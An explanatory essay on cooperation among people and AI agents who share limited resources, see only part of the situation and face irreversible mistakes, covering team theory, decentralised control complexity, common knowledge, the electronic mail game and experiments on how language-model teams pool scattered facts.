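# Cooperation under shared limits and irreversible consequences when no one sees the whole

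## The problem and a worked example

People, organisations and, increasingly, AI systems often share resources such as an aquifer, a fish stock, a budget or a road. All of them gain if everyone shows restraint, but any of them can do damage that affects everyone. The problem is harder when no member of the group sees the whole situation or can decide for the rest, and when some mistakes are permanent. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. A driver in heavy traffic may let another car cross the lane only if its driver commits to moving on. Countries would gain from sharing medical supplies in a pandemic, but each comes under great pressure to break such an agreement once the crisis arrives. Rules that bind everyone are a common remedy. They can make joint action more stable because nobody needs to fear what the others will do, but a rule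 strict enough to be safe may also forbid joint action that all the parties would have wanted.

A party's local view is the part of the situation it can observe, and communication can expand it. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which models teams of software agents, an agent's view includes the state of its own work, the commitments it is party to and the messages addressed to it. A shared constraint is a limit on the parties' combined actions, such as a budget or a safe harvest. An irreversible action has effects that nobody can undo, or that could be undone only through losses the parties could not bear. Final authority is the right to make decisions for the group that no one can block or reverse. Under mutual limitation, the other parties or a rule that binds everyone restricts each party's freedom to act, so nobody has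 unrestricted final authority.

### Three farms and one reservoir

Three farms share a reservoir. If they draw more than 10 units in total in a season, salt water gets in and permanently ruins the reservoir. Each farm needs either 2 or 6 units, with equal probability and independently of the others, and knows only its own need. For now, we assume that water beyond that need has no value to the farm.

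| Farms that need 6 | Probability | Total need | Most the reservoir can safely give | Share of each farm that needs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 6 | 6 | – |
| 1 | 3/8 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 18 | 10 | 3⅓ |

If every farm takes what it needs, the reservoir is ruined whenever two or three of them need 6 units. The probability of this each season is 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, so the reservoir's chance of lasting ten seasons is 1 in 1,024. A planner who sees all three needs would give out 6 units when all three are low and 10 otherwise, for an average of 1/8 × 6 + 7/8 × 10 = 9.5 units per season.

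Without the planner, the farms can agree on a rule in advance but cannot exchange messages during the season. Each farm's rule consists of two numbers, how much it draws when it needs 2 units and how much it draws when it needs 6. All three may need 6 at once, so a rule that is always safe must keep the three high-need draws to a total of 10 or less. The three low-need draws can meet at most 6 units of need in total. Each farm is in either condition half the time, so no safe rule can serve more than ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8.0 units on average. Equal quotas of 3⅓ reach this maximum, because each farm uses either 2 units or 3⅓, an average of 2⅔, and the three together average 8. Quotas of 6, 2 and 2 would also serve 8.0 on average, so comparing averages does not settle which farm, if any, should have a larger share.

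Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, analyzes a similar problem. Several managers each know the stock of only one resource. They contribute to a joint product that uses all the resources in equal amounts, and anything they hold back has a less valuable use elsewhere. With full information, each would contribute exactly as much as the smallest stock allows. Arrow then requires that each decision depend only on what the decision-maker knows, a condition he calls informational feasibility. He proves that the best rule under this condition is a common ceiling, where each manager contributes everything they have up to a fixed amount. The quota has the same form, since each farm takes what it needs up to 3⅓. Arrow uses probabilities to set his ceiling, because a mismatch between his managers only wastes material, whereas the farms need a ceiling that holds in the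 worst season.

With that caution, the farms give up 1.5 units a season. When just one farm needs 6, the quotas let the three farms draw 7⅓ units in total, leaving 2⅔ units in the reservoir that the farm could safely have used. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) describes the same loss in software. Two agents that share a budget of 10 can each make a valid spend of 6 and together exceed it. Separate quotas prevent this, but they also stop one agent from using what the other leaves.

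The farms can close the gap without a planner if each sends the others one bit, "2" or "6", before drawing. The right division depends only on those three bits. Farms that announce 2 draw 2, and those that announce 6 divide the rest equally, up to 6 each, which gives the shares in the last column of the table. Total use is again 6 in one season out of eight and 10 in the others, so the average is back at 9.5.

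Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, found something similar in a larger setting, where one manager allocates a scarce resource among many enterprises and each enterprise manager knows only local conditions. The resource manager announces a price, and the enterprises reply with their demands. After this single exchange, sending the resource manager complete production data would not increase expected output. The percentage loss relative to full communication among everyone shrinks towards zero as the number of enterprises grows. The proofs rely on a quadratic form of production, and Groves and Radner say that they leave out what would induce managers to report accurately.

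### When a farm can sell its spare water

So far, the three farms could just as well be three fields with one owner. Parties with the same goal form a common-interest team, in which only information and coordination can go wrong. In a mixed-motive setting, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The term "mixed-motive" comes from Schelling (1980). *The Strategy of Conflict* illustrates the difference with Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty on separate trains, each choosing whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins when they meet, they are pure opponents. If both win by meeting and do not care where, they are partners with a coordination problem. If both win by meeting but each prefers a different station, their motives are mixed, as Schelling also finds in strikes, wars and negotiations.

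If the farms have separate owners, each of whom counts only the water that reaches his own land, their interests partly conflict, because when two farms need 6 units each, every extra unit for one comes out of the other's share. The owners still have no reason to misreport their needs, since a farm that needs 2 gains nothing from a larger share and a farm that needs 6 would only hurt itself by announcing 2.

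Suppose, though, that a farm can sell spare water to a buyer outside the valley. Schelling notes that side payments can turn a game of pure common interest into a mixed one, and here the chance of a sale makes lying profitable. Suppose a farm needs 2 units but announces 6, while its neighbours tell the truth. With probability 1/4 both neighbours need 2, and the farm receives 6 units, 4 of them spare. With probability 1/2 one neighbour needs 6, and the farm receives 4, with 2 spare. With probability 1/4 both need 6, and the farm receives 3⅓, with 1⅓ spare. On average it has ¼ × 4 + ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1⅓ = 2⅓ units to sell, compared with none if it is honest. Of these, an average of 1⅓ units would have gone to neighbours who needed them, and the remaining unit would have stayed in the reservoir. The lie never endangers the reservoir, because the shares still add up to no more than 10.

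The farm's need is private information, something one party knows and the others do not. Every farm can reason as this one did, so the likely outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that if everybody believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would have reason to prove it wrong. Truthful announcements are not an equilibrium once water can be sold, because under the sharing rule a farm gets more water by announcing 6 than by announcing 2, whatever its neighbours announce. In equilibrium, all three farms announce 6 every season regardless of need, so the messages carry no information and each farm receives 3⅓ units. The farms' own needs again get 8.0 units, and the other 2 leave the valley.

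John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III* supplied the general method for such cases. Players who are unsure of one another's payoffs assign probabilities to what those payoffs might be. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each version of a player (such as the farm when it needs 2 and the same farm when it needs 6) does the best it can against the strategies of every version of the other players. *Epistemic Game Theory*, a chapter on these games, adds that the payoffs are often lower than fully informed players would reach in equilibrium.

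A group can also have more than one equilibrium, as the farms do if there are no messages or sales and each farm loses the equivalent of 7 units of water when the reservoir is destroyed. If the neighbours keep to quotas of 3⅓, a farm that needs 6 could take an extra 1⅓ units, but this destroys the reservoir whenever both neighbours need 6, an expected loss of ¼ × 7 = 1.75. Taking the full 6 gains 2⅔ units but brings an expected loss of ¾ × 7 = 5.25, so the farm does better to keep to its quota. If it instead expects the neighbours to take whatever they need, drawing 6 rather than 2 gains 4 units and raises the chance of ruin from 1/4 to 3/4, which adds an expected loss of 3.5. It therefore draws 6, and so does everyone else. The same farms can settle into restraint or overuse, depending on what each expects of the others. Myerson credits Schelling with the insight that anything in the players'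 surroundings or history that draws attention to one equilibrium can lead them to play it. A quota that all three farms have heard of could lead them to restraint in this way.

### Taking the features away in turn

If every farm can see all three needs, false messages become pointless and the farms can reach 9.5 units. The owners can still disagree, because in half of all seasons the total need exceeds 10 and at least one farm must get less than it needs.

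If the safe limit rises to 18, each farm takes what it needs, an average of 4 units per farm and 12 for all three. Hidden needs and selfish owners then do no harm, because no farm's draw affects another.

The farms have to plan for the worst season because the damage from an overdraft is permanent. If they could repair the reservoir, a bolder rule would be attractive, in which each farm draws 2 units when it needs 2 and 4 when it needs 6. This rule delivers an average of 9.0 units a season, one more than quotas, and breaks the limit only when all three farms need 6, which happens one season in eight. It is therefore worth adopting as long as the loss from each repair is less than 8 units. If the damage is permanent, the same rule destroys the reservoir within ten seasons with probability 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, about 74%. The farms also can't learn by trial and error, because the most informative error,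 an overdraft, destroys the reservoir.

If the farms had one owner, or if no one would buy spare water, there would be no conflict of interest. One bit from each farm, reported honestly, would then be enough, because no one would profit from hiding the truth.

Final authority is a different kind of change because it adds a power. Suppose one farm sets everybody's draw but knows only its own need. When it needs 6 units, it takes 6 and leaves its neighbours 2 each, and all 10 units do some good. When it needs 2, it allows each neighbour up to 4, and they use 3 each on average, for a total of 8. The overall average is 9.0, which is better than quotas but short of the planner because the farm in charge doesn't know its neighbours' needs. That farm always gets what it needs, an average of 4 units, while each neighbour averages 2½, less than the 2⅔ it had under equal quotas. The neighbours therefore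 have good reason to prefer mutual limitation even though it wastes more water, and a promise of greater efficiency will not by itself persuade them to give it up.

### Who studies which part

Team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s, treats the farms as if they had one owner and works out what each should do given what it knows. *TeamGym* (2026) applies the same set-up to AI agents that share a payoff but work from different source material and have a limited budget for messages. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, showed how easily the assumption of a common goal can fail. In a company whose units keep their own profits, a manager may do better by sending head office false information, unless the pay rules prevent it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) dates the wider focus on incentives to Leonid Hurwicz's 1972 work, which extended mechanism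 theory to self-interested participants with private information. Bargaining theory studies what such parties can agree on and what makes their threats and promises believable.

Distributed computing studies machines that hold different parts of a shared state and have to act before they can compare everything. It covers what a machine can distinguish and which steps it can safely take without coordinating. Heng draws on both for teams of AI agents, and holds that a system must check actions that change the world, most of which cannot be undone, before they go through.

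Cooperative AI is an attempt to bring these strands together. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues propose that the field cover AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, improve their joint welfare. They name four capabilities, all of which the farms need: understanding one another's needs, communicating them, committing to a promised draw, and maintaining an institution such as a quota. They separate "vertical" problems, in which a machine serves a principal whose wishes come first, from "horizontal" ones, in which there are several principals whose wishes all count. Aligning one machine with one person is a vertical problem, and they leave it largely to others. They also warn that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude outsiders, and that it is close to skill at coercion.

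They argued for a new field partly because cooperation had been neglected. Two-player games with simple rankings of outcomes come in 144 forms, and nearly all contain some common interest, yet AI's famous successes were in games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They found that around 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent work were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. They sorted the papers by keyword and call the result a rough proxy, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. They describe the field as a bet about which conversations will prove productive. The agenda sorts cooperation problems by how far interests conflict, who is cooperating, and whether the researcher takes the side of one party or of the whole population. Its main dimensions do not include whether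 the parties can repair a mistake, although in the reservoir example that alone determines whether to choose a rule that serves 9.0 units or one that serves 8.0.

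## Acting on a partial view

The three farms on the reservoir lost 1.5 units of water a season under quotas, even with a single owner, because no farm could see the others' needs. Marschak and Radner's team decision problem generalizes this difficulty. The state of the world x is random, with known probabilities. Each member i makes an observation yᵢ and has a decision rule dᵢ that turns it into an action, aᵢ = dᵢ(yᵢ). The team has one payoff, u(x, a₁, …, aₙ), which depends on the state and everyone's actions. The team chooses all the rules together, before anyone observes anything, to maximize the expected payoff.

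Some theories of teamwork define a team partly by its joint commitments and shared beliefs. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) value these only when they increase the team's reward.

A natural way to look for good rules is to improve one member's rule as far as possible while holding the others fixed, then do the same for the next member, until no single change helps. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) calls the result person-by-person optimal and warns that it is generally not the best the team can do. Suppose a team of two depots earns 1 if both keep the old timetable, 2 if both switch to a new one, and nothing if they differ. If both are using the old timetable, neither can raise the team's earnings by switching alone, although the team earns half of what it could.

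### When an action is also a signal

In the simplest team problems, everyone acts once and nobody's action changes what anyone else observes. Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample drops the second condition. A position x on a line is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The first member sees x exactly and can shift it. The second member sees the new position blurred by noise with a standard deviation of 1, and guesses that position. The team's penalty is 0.04 times the square of the shift, plus the square of the error in the guess.

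If a single controller who remembers everything faces a problem with linear movements, squared costs and bell-curve noise, linear rules are the best it can use. One might expect the same of two members. Suppose the first member multiplies the position by some number a, and the second makes the best possible guess. The expected cost is

(1 − a)² + 25a² / (1 + 25a²),

where the first term pays for the shift and the second for the error. Its lowest value is about 0.96. The team can reach it either by pushing nearly every position to 0 (a ≈ 0.04) or by leaving positions almost alone (a ≈ 0.96).

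Suppose the first member moves every positive position to +5 and every negative one to −5. The average cost of the shifts is 2 − 2√(2/π), or about 0.40. The second member only has to tell +5 from −5, and noise makes it choose wrongly less than once in a million times, so these errors add almost nothing to the cost. The total cost of this crude rule is less than half that of the best linear rule.

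It works because the shift also carries a message. A blurred reading of 4.3 means "+5" only to someone who knows the first member's rule. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain why dynamic programming, the standard method of planning backwards from the last step, therefore fails. The method requires that the expected future payoff, given what the decision-maker knows, not depend on the rules used earlier. In a team it does, because the other members' rules determine what each member's observations mean.

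Nayyar and colleagues note that some linear rule is optimal if each member knows everything known to those whose actions affect its observations. The first member would then have nothing to signal, because the second would already know x.

### Situations that look alike

A rule that does well on average can still fail badly in some situations. Where mistakes are permanent, a team may want a rule that always picks an action that is valid in the current situation, for example one that stays within a budget or has the necessary approval. According to Heng, such a rule exists exactly when, for every possible observation, all the situations that produce it share at least one valid action.

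The proof starts from the fact that a rule picks one action for each observation. If the rule never fails, that action must be valid in every situation that produces the observation, so those situations share a valid action. Conversely, if the situations that produce each observation share a valid action, a rule that picks it never fails. Heng credits the underlying idea to older work in machine learning and distributed computing, and claims the exact condition for valid actions as new.

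Picking at random helps only up to a limit. If k situations look the same and no action is valid in more than one of them, no rule can guarantee a success rate above 1/k. Because the situations look the same, a rule gives each action the same probability in all of them. Each action succeeds in at most one situation, so the k success rates add up to at most 1, and the lowest is at most 1/k. Picking with equal probability among k actions, one valid in each situation, reaches this bound.

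The team can do better when look-alike situations share some valid actions. Suppose three such situations allow the actions A or B, B or C, and A or C. No single action works in all three, but a random pick from A, B and C succeeds two times in three in each of them. A long enough hint can also help. When ten look-alike situations each need a different action, three bits can sort them into only eight groups, so at least one group holds two or more situations and the guaranteed success rate is at most 1/2. Four bits can distinguish all ten situations, so the team can always choose the right action.

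These are worst-case guarantees, which can be the wrong goal. If one of three look-alike situations occurs 98% of the time, a rule that treats every case as that one will be right 98% of the time and wrong whenever either of the others occurs. As with the farms' bolder rule, this may be acceptable if failures are easy to repair.

The same reasoning limits what a team can gain from discussion. A team's joint observation is everything its members would know if they pooled their local views. If two situations have the same joint observation, the members' first messages are the same in both, because each message depends only on its sender's view. Every later message and the team's final action are also the same, because they depend only on those views and the earlier messages. If the members draw lots, the argument applies to each outcome of the draw. Discussion can help only by moving information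 from a member who has it to one who needs it, whereas a new measurement can add to the joint observation.

Heng, who works at the firm Tote AI, reports an experiment on this in a single-author company preprint dated November 2026. Each task gives a language model a log of 60 events in which three teams commit, revert or re-apply changes to one parameter, and the model has to name the current version. Heng prepared 40 tasks in two forms, one with the last event visible and one with it hidden. When the event is hidden, any of three versions could be current, so a guess has a 1 in 3 chance of being right.

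| Set-up | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that cannot read the hidden event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A tool that can read it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

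None of the low scores is significantly above chance. They were very unlikely to be, because the prompt was the same whichever event Heng had hidden. The scores mainly confirm that the tasks contained no accidental clues and that the missing fact was all the model lacked.

How models behave without the fact is less predictable. The model in the main study lowered its stated confidence from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45. In a companion study with 80 new tasks, random guessing would get 26.7 right on average. Claude Opus 5.5 got 13 to 21 right, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got 0 to 6. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku answered as if the hidden event had changed nothing, which was always wrong in this study. A team member that replaces a missing fact with an assumption can therefore do worse than one that guesses at random.

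Showing everyone every fact is expensive, so it matters which facts a decision needs. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. Heng proposes a simpler search that finds two situations that look the same in the current view but allow different actions, adds the cheapest fact that distinguishes them, and repeats until no such pair remains. In 200 simulated purchasing projects whose rules changed two or three times, this search let through no invalid purchases and blocked none that full information would have allowed, at 28% of the cost of showing every fact. The design guaranteed the absence of errors because the program could check every case, so the saving is the more informative result.

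### How hard the best rules are to find

Most teams act more than once, and the usual model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step every member receives an observation and acts, the team collects a common reward, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on everyone's actions. A member's rule must specify an action for every sequence of observations it might have received so far. With two possible observations and two actions, each member has 14 such sequences over three steps and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible rules, so two members have about 268 million possible pairs of rules. Over four steps they have about 10¹⁸.

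A single agent also has an enormous number of rules to choose from, but it can work backwards and find the best action for each sequence of observations separately. A team member cannot do this because its best action after one sequence depends on what the others would do after every sequence they might have seen.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how much harder planning becomes when control is split among agents who each have a partial view. With a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete for one agent. A computer can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, though probably not in polynomial time. For two or more agents the problem is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential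 time. No polynomial-time method can solve every case, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles of given types can fill a huge grid so that all neighbours match. In the team version, each of two agents sees one randomly chosen position on the grid and names a tile without knowing which position the other saw. The team loses a point if the positions are the same and the tiles differ, if the positions are adjacent and the tiles do not match, or if the tile in the top-left corner is wrong. An agent's rule assigns a tile to every position, so it amounts to a tiling of the whole grid, and the team can be sure of losing nothing only if a correct tiling exists. The problem is so hard because a short description can specify a grid with exponentially many positions.

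Pynadath and Tambe prove that if messages are free, instant and always correct, full reporting is at least as good as any other policy. If a plan works with silence or even false messages, fully informed members can work out what each would have said and act as they would have under that plan. The team becomes equivalent to a single agent with everyone's sensors. The table combines their results with those of Bernstein and colleagues.

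| What the members observe | No messages | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the whole state | P | P |
| Only their pooled observations reveal the state | NEXP (three or more members) | P |
| Even pooled observations leave the state uncertain | NEXP | PSPACE |
| They receive no feedback at all | NP | NP |

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Free messages make the most difference in the two middle rows, where members know different things. In the last row, all members are equally ignorant and have nothing to report.

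If messages can carry a penalty, most of this advantage disappears in the worst case, because the general problem then includes cases where the penalty is so large that the team should stay silent. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, find that adding such communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged for every class of problem they study. They also describe easier classes, including some where each robot's movements and observations do not depend on the other's. Such worst-case results rule out a fast general method, but many practical teams face easier problems.

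### A coordinator who knows only what is public

Most teams have some information in common, such as a forecast or a record of past decisions. Nayyar and colleagues use this shared information to turn the team's problem into one for a single decision-maker. Suppose two repair crews hear the same forecast, storm or calm. Each crew also sees whether its own power line is damaged, then decides whether to go out or wait. A crew's rule must cover four combinations of forecast and damage, so each crew has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and together the two crews have 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs of rules.

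A coordinator who heard the forecast but could not see the lines would not know enough to choose good actions for the crews, but could give each crew a small rule, such as "go out if your line is damaged". Nayyar and colleagues call this a prescription. Each crew has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs for a storm and 16 for calm weather. The coordinator can find the best pair for each forecast separately, comparing 32 pairs instead of 256. The result is just as good, because any two full rules consist of one pair of prescriptions for a storm and another for calm weather. Nobody has to be the coordinator, since both crews hear the forecast and can do the same calculation, as long as they break ties in the same way.

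Over many steps, the method runs as follows.

1. The coordinator looks at the public record, which contains everything that all members know.
2. The coordinator assigns a probability to each combination of the current state and the members' private memories, as *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) sets out.
3. The coordinator gives each member a prescription based on those probabilities.
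4. Each member applies its prescription to what it knows privately, and acts.
5. The members add to the public record whatever they have agreed to share, and the coordinator updates the probabilities.

The coordinator is a single agent with incomplete information, so planning backwards works again. The method also handles actions that double as signals. Mahajan and Mannan give the example of two devices that share a radio channel. Each sees only whether it has a packet of data waiting and whether the other has just transmitted. The coordinator can interpret a device's silence because it chose the device's prescription. If the prescription was to transmit whenever the device had a packet, silence means it had none, but if the prescription was to stay silent, the coordinator learns nothing from the silence.

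The savings depend on how much the members share. A member with ten possible private observations and two actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 prescriptions at every step, and the number doubles with each further observation. If the members share nothing, the coordinator has to fix all their rules in advance and gains nothing. Liu and Zhang (2023) show in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* that sharing can make some problems much easier if the observations also reveal enough about the state. Their method keeps a compressed version of the shared record and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential time. They need further assumptions about the problem's structure to find the best joint plan for a team with a common payoff.

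### What language-model teams do with scattered facts

In Heng's experiment nobody held the missing fact. Psychologists have long used hidden-profile tasks to study the opposite case, where the group has every fact it needs but no single member has them all. The facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and members can find the correct one only by combining what each of them alone knows. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose between a hill, a town beyond a tunnel and a city across a bridge. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. One also knows that the river is almost up to the bridge, another that a dam is about to release water, a third that a truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth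 that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1%. To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round on 18 of the tasks. GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so the groups failed because they didn't bring those facts into the discussion.

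Longer discussion did little to improve GPT-4.1's accuracy on three of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 10.8% after 5 rounds to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Telling the agents to share all their information raised it only to 46.7%. A short procedure worked better on the set of 18 tasks. Each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the strongest evidence before voting. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0%, and that of two Gemini models to more than 70%. People have the same difficulty, though less severely. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues also gave to human groups, accuracy was 12.5% before discussion, 38.5% after it, and 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

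The 30.1% figure doesn't show how often teams of agents typically fail. Most of the tasks came from a generator, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. The models are also no longer the newest. The gains from forced disclosure are stronger evidence, because they come from comparing the same models on the same tasks.

*TeamGym*, from October 2026, uses more realistic material, with 341 problems drawn from 12 collections of legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each problem, the researchers identified a minimal set of facts that together determine the answer. In the first condition, one model received all the facts. In the second, a team received the same facts, one per member, and had to communicate. In the third, each member had to find its fact in a longer document. Averaged over eight models,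 the success rate fell by 22.9 percentage points from the first condition to the second, and by a further 19.9 from the second to the third. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts, which probably raises the success rate in the first condition somewhat.

Some of the follow-up tests show why full reporting, which is optimal in Pynadath and Tambe's model, can harm a real team. In one set of tax problems, all members reported at once, including some who had documents to read but no relevant fact. The team succeeded 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted the messages from members without a relevant fact and had the model decide again, success rose to 68.9%. The theorem assumes that irrelevant messages don't harm the members who receive them, but they evidently harmed these models. Very short messages also reduced success. With GPT-5.5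 on two legal collections, increasing the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens (word fragments) raised success from 55.3% to 78.6%, and doubling it again brought no further gain.

Training can improve how a team communicates without teaching it to decide well in a new field. *TeamGym* trained a small model to play both the coordinator and the members, and rewarded it only for the quality of the final answer. On contract problems, the average score rose from 11.97% to 22.38%, and the share of problems in which the coordinator questioned every member rose from 80.6% to 100%. On merger agreements, which the model had not trained on, the coordinator again questioned everyone, but the score rose only from 5.12% to 5.58%.

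Members can also make choices that each look correct but cannot all hold. Suppose one check requires A = B, another B = C and a third A ≠ C. Any two can hold, but not all three. Heng looked for such conflicts in 40 tasks where agents had to match the terms used in several databases. One agent that saw everything left no hidden conflicts. When each agent saw only one pair of databases, conflicts remained in 9 of the 40 tasks, and checking each pair separately found none of them. A check of the whole network caught all nine, but every agent involved then deleted its own link, although removing one would have been enough. The average quality of the matches fell slightly.

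## Agreeing to act together

The groups in the hidden-profile tasks failed because their members did not share what they knew. A group can also fail when every member knows all the relevant facts, if each will act only when sure that the others will too. Each member then has to consider what the others know about one another.

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) rank the ways a group can know something. The weakest is distributed knowledge, which is whatever follows from the members' combined observations. Knowledge is stronger when every member knows the fact, and stronger still when every member knows that every member knows it. A fact is common knowledge when this continues without end.

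A puzzle about two children with muddy foreheads shows why the levels matter. Each child sees the other's forehead but not her own, so both know that at least one of them is muddy. Each must also allow that her own forehead may be clean, in which case the other sees no mud. If their father keeps asking whether either can prove that she is muddy, both will always answer no. Suppose he first tells them together that at least one is muddy. Both still answer no to his first question, but a child who saw a clean forehead would have answered yes. Each therefore realises that she is muddy, and both answer yes the second time. Both children already knew what he announced, and telling each of them privately would not have helped.

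### Two generals and a messenger

The standard example of a failure to start is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Suppose the messenger happens to get through every time.

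1. General A sends "attack at dawn" and B receives it. B knows the plan, but A does not know whether the message arrived, so A will not attack.
2. B sends a confirmation and A receives it. A now knows that B knows the plan, but B does not know whether the confirmation arrived. If it did not, A is still unsure and will stay in camp, so B will not attack.
3. A confirms the confirmation and B receives it. Now A does not know whether this last message arrived. If it did not, B is still in the position of step 2, so A will not attack.

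Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived. Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of deliveries is enough. With no deliveries, B doesn't know about the attack. Suppose k deliveries are never enough but some plan works with k + 1. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if the message doesn't arrive. So the last message was unnecessary and k deliveries would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

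Reliable delivery does not guarantee common knowledge if the delivery time is uncertain, as Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) show in *Common knowledge revisited*. Suppose a message always arrives within a second but does not include its sending time. After one second the sender knows that the receiver has it, but each further level of "she knows that he knows" takes another second, so the two never reach common knowledge, which requires infinitely many levels. If both read the same clock and the message includes its sending time, it becomes common knowledge one second after that time. Real clocks never match perfectly, so at a fine enough timescale nothing new ever becomes common knowledge.

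People coordinate anyway, partly because few joint actions need to be exactly simultaneous. If the generals can win by attacking within a second of each other, and messages always arrive within a second, A can send the order and attack immediately, and B can attack on receiving it. But if the messenger might never arrive, no plan can guarantee even this looser coordination.

### The electronic mail game

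The generals insist on certainty, but most people would accept some risk. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) recast the problem so that the players weigh gains against losses. The version below uses the probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, with payoffs chosen for illustration.

Two players face situation a with probability 51% or situation b with probability 49%, and only player 1 learns which. Each player chooses A or B. Both earn 1 if they both choose A in situation a or both choose B in situation b. A player who chooses B alone loses 2, and every other payoff is 0. In situation b, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's computer, and each computer automatically answers every message it receives. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each player sees how many messages their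 own computer has sent before choosing.

Assume that player 1 chooses A in situation a. If player 2 has received nothing, situation a is about 99% likely, so he chooses A. Suppose player 1 has sent one message and had no answer. Either her message got lost, with probability 1%, or it arrived and the answer got lost, with probability 0.99 × 1% = 0.99%. Given that she got no answer, there is a 50.25% chance that her message got lost, in which case player 2 has received nothing and chooses A. If she chose B, she would lose 2 with probability 50.25% and gain at most 1 otherwise, an average of −0.51 at best, so she also chooses A.

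Player 2 faces the same odds if he has sent one answer and heard nothing more, and the argument repeats for every number of messages. Even after a hundred deliveries, when both players know that choosing B together would benefit them, both choose A. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a jump, because choosing B together is an equilibrium if situation b is common knowledge, but not at any finite depth of knowledge. The result depends on the assumption about player 1, since without it always choosing B is also an equilibrium. According to *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015), that equilibrium disappears if choosing B together in situation a brings a loss instead of a payoff of zero. *Faulty Communication* finds that players also fail to coordinate on B with more realistic timing and with more than two players.

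The players would do better with fewer confirmations. Suppose player 1 sends one message in situation b, nobody replies, and player 2 chooses B if he receives it. By choosing B, player 1 then gains an average of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. Player 2 chooses B only when he knows that she has done so. Over both situations, their average payoffs rise from 0.51 to about 0.99. The automatic replies had removed this equilibrium by giving each player a reason to doubt what the other would do. Player 1 must still accept a small risk of acting alone. If her loss from acting alone were more than 99 times her gain from acting together, a 99% reliable message would not be enough.

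### Belief at the moment of acting

Many theories of teamwork held that members need common belief in their plan, which is like common knowledge except that beliefs can be false. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, argue that this requirement is too strong when members act at different times. In one of their examples, General Y finds an enemy too strong for her alone and has to move on before General Z arrives. She sets traps behind the enemy and leaves a soldier to tell Z about them. The next morning, a false report convinces her that the enemy has captured Z. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps, and attacks, and the enemy retreats into them. The generals win together, although they never both believe in the plan at the same time.

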